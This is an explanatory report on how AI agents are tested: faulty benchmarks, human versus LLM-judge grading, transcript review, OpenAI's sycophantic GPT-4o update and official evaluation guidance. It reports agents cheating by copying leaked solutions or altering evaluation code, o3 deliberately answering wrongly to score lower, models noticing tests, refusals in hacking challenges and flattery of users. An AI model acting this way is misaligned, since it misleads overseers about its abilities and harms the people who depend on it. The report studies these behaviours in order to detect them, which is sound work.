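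Anthropic also describes a fault in tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. In some tasks, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Claude models followed the instructions and lost marks, while models that ignored the target did better. This kind of fault is worse than random error because it can rank a model higher even though it follows instructions less closely.

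For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of its task collection, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, about a third of the collection in total. METR usually changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, it was easy to cheat on or its scoring contained an error. Most models' estimated abilities stayed within the earlier margins of error. But METR added 73 new tasks at the same time, so the new estimates don't show how much the faults had affected the earlier ones.

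Kirgis and colleagues found even more faults in τ-bench Airline, a test in which agents handle bookings and refunds for simulated customers. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed or that better agents failed more often than worse ones. Two LLM judges then assessed the transcripts, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

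When Kirgis and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, the chance that an agent would complete a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents. This implies that the rate on the faulty tasks was only about 1.6%. However, their instructions to the LLM judges covered only failed runs, so their search was much more likely to raise scores than to lower them. The same test also has faults that inflate scores, such as passing some empty responses.

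### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the grader runs the tests that came with the project's own solution. OpenAI built the collection in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the unfair ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

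*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which was not mentioned in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

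The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5% to 10% of the collection was flawed, so the gap between the two estimates is much smaller than the 59.4% suggests. If no model could solve those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to it.

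Some models passed problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the description did not explicitly require the option "edit_only", but the tests did. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the option from the software's release notes. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, presumably because they were in its training data.

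OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro. The audit is a reason to keep people checking tests, but also a reason not to rely on one human check at the start, since three experts per problem had missed many of these faults in 2024. The later review had more people per problem, and they knew which problems a strong model kept failing. An airline could similarly have a supervisor examine any refund case that every version of the assistant fails.

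### Code that passed its tests but was not ready to use

METR looked for the opposite error by having people review code that had passed tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now a very old model, attempted 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests that the projects' programmers had written. Its code passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then read 15 patches, each for a different task, and judged that the projects could accept none of them without substantial extra work.

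That result is weaker evidence against automated tests than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 patches had also failed the tests. The tests and the reviewers disagreed on only four patches, which had passed the tests. None of those four included adequate new tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not do its main job properly.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four patches. The tasks had taken the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours, so a patch that wasn't ready to use could still have saved time. METR calls the repair times very rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

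In a larger study, METR (2026) found that maintainers would not accept roughly half of the AI patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them.

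METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR recorded the rate as 50%. The adjusted rates were, on average, about 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. The adjusted figure is fairer, but it assumes that the maintainers' strictness reduces acceptance of human and AI patches in the same proportion.

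Untidy code was one common reason for rejection. Other rejected patches broke something else in the project or failed to solve the original problem, so the tests had missed bugs as well as style problems.

Each model in the study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. But METR also made acceptance easier by telling the maintainers not to object if a patch lacked new tests.

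METR also counted every patch that failed the automated tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems, and they found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit suggests that such cases are not very rare. If so, the real gap is somewhat smaller.

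Some of the problems that led maintainers to reject patches are easy to check for automatically. Programs can check formatting, and an LLM judge can look for missing documentation. But someone had to compare passing patches with what the project wanted before anyone knew which checks to add. If the airline's code checks only that the refund is correct, supervisors need to read some of the passing conversations to find out whether they would want customers to have them.

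### Reading transcripts

A failing score doesn't tell a team whether an agent couldn't do a task, refused to do it or never had a fair chance. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a method for finding out. The researchers come from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and other organisations. A log, in their usage, is any record of a system's run, including the transcript. Their method goes as follows:

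1. Decide what the analysis is for, such as finding out whether a low score reflects a lack of ability.
2. Put the transcripts in a searchable database and deal with incomplete runs.
3. Read a sample.
4. Turn the question into signs that a reader could point to, such as an explicit refusal.
5. Build a scanner, which is a program or an LLM that looks for those signs in every transcript.
6. Compare the scanner's findings with human labels.
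7. Use the results, for example to repair a task or run a proper statistical analysis.

Reviewers can choose the sample in the third step deliberately instead of drawing it at random. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading passing runs that took suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a time or length limit, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Reading only the beginning and end of long transcripts lets a person cover more of them, though some need a full reading. At the airline, a supervisor might start with refunds that the assistant settled without looking up the booking.

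The researchers' worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. When they read some transcripts, they saw agents decline important steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. The score counted these refusals as failed attempts, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how well the model could carry out a cyberattack, a serious mistake in a safety test. Distinguishing refusal from inability also helps when fixing an assistant that handles refunds. An assistant that won't pay a valid refund needs different instructions, while one that can't find the booking needs a better search tool.

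Transcripts also show agents cheating. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from several organisations. Agents asked to fix a bug found the finished fix in the project's later history. Others searched the web for a hacking challenge and copied the answer from a blog. Some altered the evaluation code to report success. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 study because the agent had found the human programmer's solution online.

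Whether a shortcut counts as cheating can depend on the instructions, so a reviewer needs to see both the instructions and the agent's actions. A successful shortcut inflates the score, but Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which o3 tried and failed to find a leaked solution. The attempt did not affect the score, but a company deciding how far to trust the model would still want to know about it.

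A model may also detect that it is being tested. In one test of harmful behaviour, error messages included a folder name such as "/benchmark/", which revealed the test, and people discovered this only later. A fictional customer called "Test Customer" could also reveal the test in the airline's suite. If the assistant follows the refund policy more carefully when it detects a test, a good score is weak evidence of how it will treat real customers.

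In a case that Kirgis and colleagues take from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would count against it and that it should deliberately answer wrongly. From its score alone, o3 would have seemed not to know the answers. But a transcript can reveal such reasoning only if the model writes it down. Words such as "test" are also poor evidence of test awareness by themselves, because programmers and coding agents use them all the time. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing test transcripts with transcripts of real use, and they list the best way to detect test awareness as an open question.

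### Automated scanners and how people check them

People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so automated scanners now do much of this work. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

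Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed many refusals because the models worded them differently. The researchers then had an LLM sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first, the LLM sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of grading it, so they had to clarify its task.

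On 400 labelled transcripts, the scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right category 99.0% of the time. These results are excellent, but refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and one researcher made all the labels. The researchers also noticed in the results that some models gave up and said the challenge was unsolvable, so they changed their definition to count this as an indirect refusal. That could be wrong if the challenge really was unsolvable, as many tasks in other tests have turned out to be. A person should check a few of these cases before attributing the failure to the model.

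Dubois and colleagues recommend validating a scanner on samples from every category it uses and from both passing and failing runs. People should also read transcripts in which the scanner found nothing, ideally before seeing its result. One careful reader may be enough for a clear-cut sign, but a judgement about tone needs several. A team should repeat the validation whenever it changes the model behind the scanner.

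Faulty tests are harder to recognise than refusals. Kirgis and colleagues compared two LLM judges with their own manual review of the 50 airline tasks. They also included a separate manual review by researchers at Amazon:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged as faulty | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 80% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 92% | 66% |
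| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 96% | 73% |

The judges flagged nearly all the faulty tasks but also raised many false alarms. They would work well for a first screening. Claude flagged 33 of the 50 tasks, and someone who checked only those would have had 17 fewer to check but missed one faulty task. The reduction would be much larger in a test with fewer faults.

These figures may make the automated judges look better than they are, because Kirgis and colleagues obtained the judges' verdicts before checking the tasks by hand. The Amazon review is somewhat reassuring, since it agreed with Claude on 41 of the 50 tasks, as often as it agreed with Kirgis and colleagues. The two human teams therefore disagreed on nine tasks, so the reference labels are also open to question.

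Scanners can also look for a specific danger. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids, and used an LLM judge to find the runs in which the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are obsolete and 13 tasks is a small sample, but an airline choosing between two models would learn more from this comparison than from their overall scores.

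OpenAI later used agents to audit SWE-Bench Pro, the collection it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents then investigated these tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis.

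The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 in the review with agents. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the collection is broken and no longer recommends it. The real figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag.

The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole collection, compared with 4.1% for the review with agents. A team that relied on agents to audit its tests might therefore be better at finding good work marked wrong than bad work marked right. Bad work marked right matters more for an airline worried about paying refunds it does not owe.

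Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that an LLM scanner only moves the problem, since somebody then has to check the scanner. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task. That seems right for refusals, but less so for a vague question such as whether a task is fair, where their own figures show many false alarms.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

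On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

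OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the testing before the release. Results were generally good on OpenAI's automated tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, and a comparison of their responses with those of people using the old model suggested that they liked it. But none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

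Experienced staff also tested the model by talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well.

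The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's early explanation is that several training changes together caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which OpenAI also uses to judge its user trials. The trial therefore partly measured something the model had been trained to obtain, much as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

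The company then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when the measurements looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and explain its updates more fully. Hands-on testing still matters because tests for sycophancy will not necessarily catch the next unfamiliar problem.

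OpenAI says that it should have paid closer attention to its testers' unease. Whether it should have is hard to judge from this case alone, because people are more likely to remember a tester's unease when it proves right than when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account does not include how many testers were uneasy about this one or how often they had been uneasy about the others.

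Chance alone could easily produce such a story. Suppose a company has five testers, and each feels uneasy about one update in five, whatever its quality. If their feelings are independent, at least one tester will feel uneasy for 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of updates. After a bad release, the company could probably find a tester who had felt uneasy about it, even though these testers could not tell good updates from bad ones.

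To learn whether its supervisors' impressions are useful, the airline should have them record a verdict on every update before release, including the ones they like. Suppose they are uneasy about eight of 20 updates, including the only two that turn out badly. Six of the eight warnings would be false alarms, but if each investigation takes a day, investigating all eight to catch both bad updates may well be worthwhile.

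The airline can also test a vague worry instead of ignoring it or cancelling a release. If supervisors feel that the new assistant is too eager to please, an engineer can write 20 prompts in which the customer is angry and wrong, run them on the old and new versions, and have the supervisors compare the replies without knowing which version produced them.

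## What testing organisations do, and what official guidance asks of them

Companies rarely publish how they test their AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, interviews and a Singaporean programme that observed professional testers at work. In 2025, people still did much of the checking, usually alongside LLM judges or code. Official guidance also recommends combining human and automated checks, but most of it is voluntary, and testers still have to decide how many human labels to collect and how accurate an LLM judge must be.

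### How teams check AI agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Of the 306 survey respondents, 86 described agents in use or on trial with real users. Only 31 of those 86 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. Human review was the most common choice, at 74%, followed by LLM judges at 52% and rules at 42%.

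Those percentages represent 23, 16 and 13 people. Even if the 31 were a random sample of agent builders, the 95% interval for human review would run from about 55% to 88%. The researchers recruited them through a summit, an online course and their own professional networks, so the sample was not random. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

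The paper's abstract reports that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. A team would have chosen human review whether it read five replies a month or every reply.

The category also combines two jobs. Some experts graded answers during development, as the airline's supervisors would when testing a new version. Others approved an agent's actions in daily use, as engineers do when they decide whether to carry out a repair it suggests. Most of the agents (68%) took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. If a supervisor had to approve every refund, the airline would avoid some bad payments, but it would learn little about the assistant's error rate unless somebody recorded and analysed the decisions.

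Few teams seem to have relied on LLM judges alone. The survey found that 39% combined them with human review. If that is a share of all 31 respondents, it is 12 people, or three-quarters of those who used LLM judges. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review outputs.

Two of those teams combine routing by confidence with random audits. One builds an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, and the other builds one that handles incidents in live computer systems. In both teams, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The interviews show that working teams find this practical, but they don't show how many errors it catches.

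A more basic obstacle to automation was that 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs, so they had no prompt suite to rerun after a change. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. An A/B test gives different versions to different customers to find out which they prefer, so some customers use the worse version before the team can identify it.

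Of the five teams with a suite, one had experts write it from scratch and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Two teams, including the one dealing with insurers, needed months to collect and label data. Another team's clients had their own tools and conversation styles, so no single suite would have worked for all of them. Coding agents were easier to test because a program either compiles and passes its tests or it doesn't. The insurance agent's mistakes might appear only much later, as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

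The airline is better placed than many of these teams because it has a written refund policy, years of past cases and a database that records every payment. Supervisors would still need to turn these into test cases, but the airline wouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit to learn that the assistant had paid the wrong amount.

The researchers include employees of IBM and of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and several companies that sell AI products helped to fund the work. Respondents also described their own projects. These interests could have made the teams' practices look better than they were, but they don't easily explain why so many teams admitted to having no test suite. The study's age is now a greater limitation, because the best models interviewees named were Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Teams with much better models as judges may well have automated more of their grading since.

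### Scores that nobody knows how to act on

Test results don't always show a team what to change. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), and 17 had difficulty turning test results into improvements.

Some results were too vague to act on. One team gave its chatbot to a woman who found it patronising, which the developers had not noticed. Her reaction was useful, but they couldn't tell from it whether to change the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of its questions. Other results were precise but had too many possible causes. If an assistant gives a wrong answer, the search step may have found the wrong document, or the model may have misread the right one. One practitioner described having to build a separate set of tests to find out which part had failed.

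At another company, staff could not agree on what to measure. They settled on groundedness, meaning whether the documents supplied by customers support the assistant's answers, because it was the measure they "were rejecting the least". When an interviewee asked what the company would do about a score of 0.5, and whether a bad score would lead it to withdraw the product, nobody answered. Automating the test would have produced scores more often without settling how the company should act on them.

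One remedy, described by a practitioner, is to list the hazards, turn each one into a requirement and link every test to a requirement. For the airline, a hazard might be paying someone who is not entitled to the money, and the requirement might be that the assistant checks the time of purchase before paying. If the linked test fails, the team knows which requirement the assistant has broken, though it may still have to find out why.

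IMDA's Starter Kit suggests two ways to look for the cause. A team can test one component by itself, or remove it and see how the whole application's performance changes. The airline could give the assistant the correct policy document directly, bypassing the search step. If the wrong answers stop, the search step is probably at fault. The Starter Kit recommends component tests even when the outputs look good, because an application can give the right answer after retrieving an irrelevant document.

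The interviewees relied heavily on people. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts, 13 had tried automated tests and 12 began with "vibe checks", informal tests like those OpenAI's staff ran before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Only three used LLM judges, a much smaller share than in Pan and colleagues' survey, but the two samples differ too much to show a trend. One practitioner rejected LLM judges as an untraceable "black box". Another found them useful for identifying specific weak passages, but less useful for giving a numerical score.

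Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to how LLMs behave, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. They contrast this with earlier research that treats manual testing as a burden. One such study, by Nahar and colleagues, drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses from teams at Microsoft. Van der Maden and colleagues report that it found manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and only 36.3% had proper ways of evaluating their systems.

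The interviews support a weaker conclusion than van der Maden and colleagues draw. They show that practitioners consider vibe checks indispensable and often have nothing better, but they do not show how many faults the checks find. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, and most participants lacked the tools of a large AI company. A team with a good prompt suite might depend much less on first impressions.

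Vibe checks and formal tests can overlap, however. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, judged whether each line sounded like a real person and entered a mark out of ten in a spreadsheet. This is close to a small prompt suite with a human grader. If the designer kept the prompts fixed and graded the output without knowing which version had produced it, the marks could show whether an update had made the writing worse.

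Even clear results may have no effect if they arrive too late. One practitioner described colleagues who released a product with known problems because the findings came near the end of development. The practitioner said nobody would ever pay to fix the problems afterwards. An organisation that wants its supervisors' review to influence the assistant therefore has to schedule it while there is still time to make changes.

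### What professional testers used in Singapore

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included Changi Airport's chatbot, a hospital tool that summarises medical reports and a bank's system for drafting emails to wealthy clients. Twelve of the 17 applications already had a person in their normal workflow.

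The pilot's report counts the types of grader twice, once in a table of the applications and once in the accompanying text, and the two counts differ slightly:

| Type of grader | Applications, by the table | Applications, by the text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 13 |
| LLM judges | 13 | 14 |
| Rules | 9 | 10 |
| Statistical measures, such as similarity of wording | 5 | No figure |
| Smaller models that are not LLMs | 4 | 4 |

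The discrepancy matters little in practice, because by either count at least ten of the 17 applications had both human graders and an LLM judge. People graded small, specially designed tests and checked the automated graders' scores. Testers often used rules to grade applications that extracted data, such as names and amounts, from documents.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases, but two used tens or hundreds of thousands. At five minutes an output, a person could grade 300 outputs in 25 hours, but 100,000 would take more than 8,000 hours. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, so people could have graded every output in the small tests but not in the largest.

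Changi General Hospital's summarising tool shows how testers can use code for part of a task that seems to need an LLM judge. The tool extracts key facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up checks according to medical guidelines. The testers first compared the final output with a version written by an expert. The testing firm, Softserve, then added two checks using short programs. One compared the facts the tool had extracted with the expert's list. The other ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree to see what it would recommend.

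These checks help with the difficulty van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described. If the first check fails, the tool has misread the reports. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, a later step is at fault. Similarly, the airline could check whether its assistant found the correct purchase time before checking whether it applied the 24-hour rule.

Even so, the test needs an expert. Somebody had to annotate the hospital's old records before a program could compare anything with them, and the evaluation still used an LLM to extract facts. The code also can't detect whether a doctor in a hurry would misunderstand a factually correct summary.

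The pilot's organisers advise using LLM judges "with skill and caution", which means writing the judge's instructions carefully, checking its grades against people's and continuing to monitor it for failures that nobody would otherwise notice. They also recommend explaining the judge's limitations to the managers accountable for the application, who may have no technical training. They expect some testers to replace LLM judges with rules or smaller models as they test at larger scale, since these can be cheaper and easier to understand.

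Experts had work to do at every stage, from choosing which risks to test to deciding what to do about the results. The organisers found that people generally accepted this in theory but underestimated how much of the experts' time it would take. Testers had trouble getting access to experts for four of the 17 applications, and trouble finding or creating suitable test data for 13.

Even a standard measure may need an expert to define it. Testers often grade "faithfulness" to a source, which can mean either that the source supports every statement or that it contradicts none of them. Suppose the airline's assistant promises a refund within five days, but the policy contains no time limit. The promise would pass under the second definition but fail under the first, which customers would probably prefer. An LLM judge can apply either definition, but somebody at the airline has to choose one.

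The pilot is good evidence of what testers do, but not of which methods work, because the organisers chose not to see the test results. The organisers can't tell, for example, whether applications graded by both humans and LLMs had fewer undetected faults. The participants also had commercial interests. The testing firms sell their services, and one of the pilot's stated aims was to lay the foundations for a viable market in outside testing.

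A guest article by PwC needs to be read with particular care. PwC tested two banks' applications in the pilot and has developed its own testing tools based on LLM judges. The article calls getting statistically meaningful results from human graders "nearly impossible and impractical". That may be true of a test with thousands of scenarios, but a random sample of 200 human labels is enough to estimate a pass rate of about 84% to within roughly five percentage points. PwC also reports that it has not seen judges favour applications built on the judge's own model family. Several controlled experiments have found such a bias, so a team should test its own judge rather than rely on PwC's experience.

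### Three sets of official guidance

Three official documents give the most directly relevant advice:

| | Published | Main readers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's Starter Kit | Version 1.0, January 2026 | Developers, testers and compliance staff | Testing LLM applications for five kinds of risk before release |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Technical staff who evaluate AI systems | Automated tests of language models and agents |
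| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's best practice | July 2026 | Outside evaluators | Automated tests of models, using existing test sets |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST acknowledges that automated tests can't meet every objective but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It also asked commenters when such tests are more or less useful than other kinds.

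The draft does not appear to have become final, since the Network's July document still links to the January version. NIST has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of evaluation. In November it published a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that an AI system gives its users.

The three documents are less independent than they look. The Network, whose ten members include the United States and Singapore, based much of its document on NIST's draft and refers readers to the Starter Kit, which in turn draws on the Singaporean pilot. The Starter Kit advises that automated graders should "supplement (not replace)" expert judgement, especially when the stakes are high, and then recommends that experts check a smaller sample. Both sentences closely follow PwC's guest article. The advice may well be right, but its repetition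 across several documents adds little evidence for it.

Much like Anthropic, the Starter Kit recommends rules for objective criteria and LLM judges where context matters. It adds a third option, a model specially trained to judge one quality, such as toxicity. Such a model can grade more consistently, but it takes more work and may not suit other tests. When the AI Verify Foundation chose a grader for one set of safety prompts in Moonshot, its free testing software, it picked a model that missed fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives, rather than judging by overall agreement alone.

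The Starter Kit also suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases when the risk is high. These numbers are reasonable for finding common faults but too small to rule out uncommon ones. If the airline tested 50 randomly chosen refund requests and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%.

### What the guidance asks of automated graders

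The Network warns that automation favours whatever a machine can score, but considers automated tests especially valuable for establishing a baseline or for screening, with people periodically reviewing the results.

The Network says that when a team moves from human to automated grading, one of the most important changes in procedure is to validate the automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The experiments on LLM judges strongly support this advice. The document doesn't set a sample size or a minimum level of agreement, so it's less clear when a team has done enough validation. A representative sample may also contain too few bad replies to measure the judge's catch rate, so the airline would also need a separate collection of known bad replies.

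For LLM judges, the Network also suggests options such as using multiple judges or rubrics, measuring how well they agree, and correcting the average score with prediction-powered inference. The evidence is much stronger for prediction-powered inference than for adding judges, which often make the same mistakes.

To keep testers from fooling themselves, the Network also advises teams to divide their test items into three separate groups when adjusting prompts or settings. The first group, typically two to five items, is for exploration. Of the rest, 70% to 80% are for tuning and 20% to 30% are for the final result, and nobody should look at this last group during tuning. These percentages are a starting point, because the number of items matters more than the share.

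The same principle applies to the labels used to improve a judge's instructions, so a small company may run short of data. If the airline held back 50 of its 200 labelled replies for the final check, perhaps only five of those 50 would be bad.

The Network also advises keeping full records of both the system's runs and the judge's grading. Comparing the two can reveal faults that don't show up in the scores, such as the missing tool calls in Xia and colleagues' experiment.

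The Network recommends paying particular attention to failed runs and unusual outputs when reading transcripts. The airline should also read some ordinary passing runs, since its main worry is that the grader has passed a run containing a forbidden payment.

When there are too many transcripts for people to read, the Network accepts LLM scanners, provided evaluators validate them against human labels. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, has used this approach to look for cheating. NIST says people could not feasibly have read every transcript, so CAISI gave LLM reviewers a rubric listing the known ways to cheat on each test and had them score the transcripts.

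The Network's document focuses on what models can do. It leaves out deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. It also treats tests of agents as a separate subject, although many of its practices apply to them. The airline's assistant is an agent because it looks up bookings and pays refunds, so a team that automated everything the document covers would still have to design some of its most important tests.

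### What is binding

None of the three documents legally requires the use of human or automated graders. IMDA and NIST describe their guidance as voluntary, and the Network offers its document as support for evaluators. A company could make some of the advice binding by contract, for example by requiring the supplier of its assistant to validate the LLM judge on a sample that the company's own staff have labelled.

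The European Union's AI Act goes further and legally requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can show that they comply by signing the accompanying Code of Practice, which contains more detailed commitments. The Network notes that the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Broadly, the test has to support the conclusion drawn from it, the conclusion has to hold outside the test, and others have to be able to repeat the result. A test could meet these requirements with human graders, automated graders or both. The duty to evaluate falls on the model's developer, not on an airline that only uses the model to answer customers.

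The rules that matter to most companies are the ones that already govern their business. Breaking such rules was one of the three kinds of risk that most interested the organisations in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot. Standard Chartered worried that its email generator might break the rules on investment advice. MIND Interview, which makes software for screening job candidates, measured whether its tool selected people at different rates by sex and race, because recruitment laws in many places deal with unfair bias. A program can calculate those rates for every new version, but someone who knows the law has to decide which differences are acceptable.

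Air Canada is in a similar position. It had to compensate Jake Moffatt because its chatbot gave him wrong information, and a certificate from a voluntary test would not have made that information correct.
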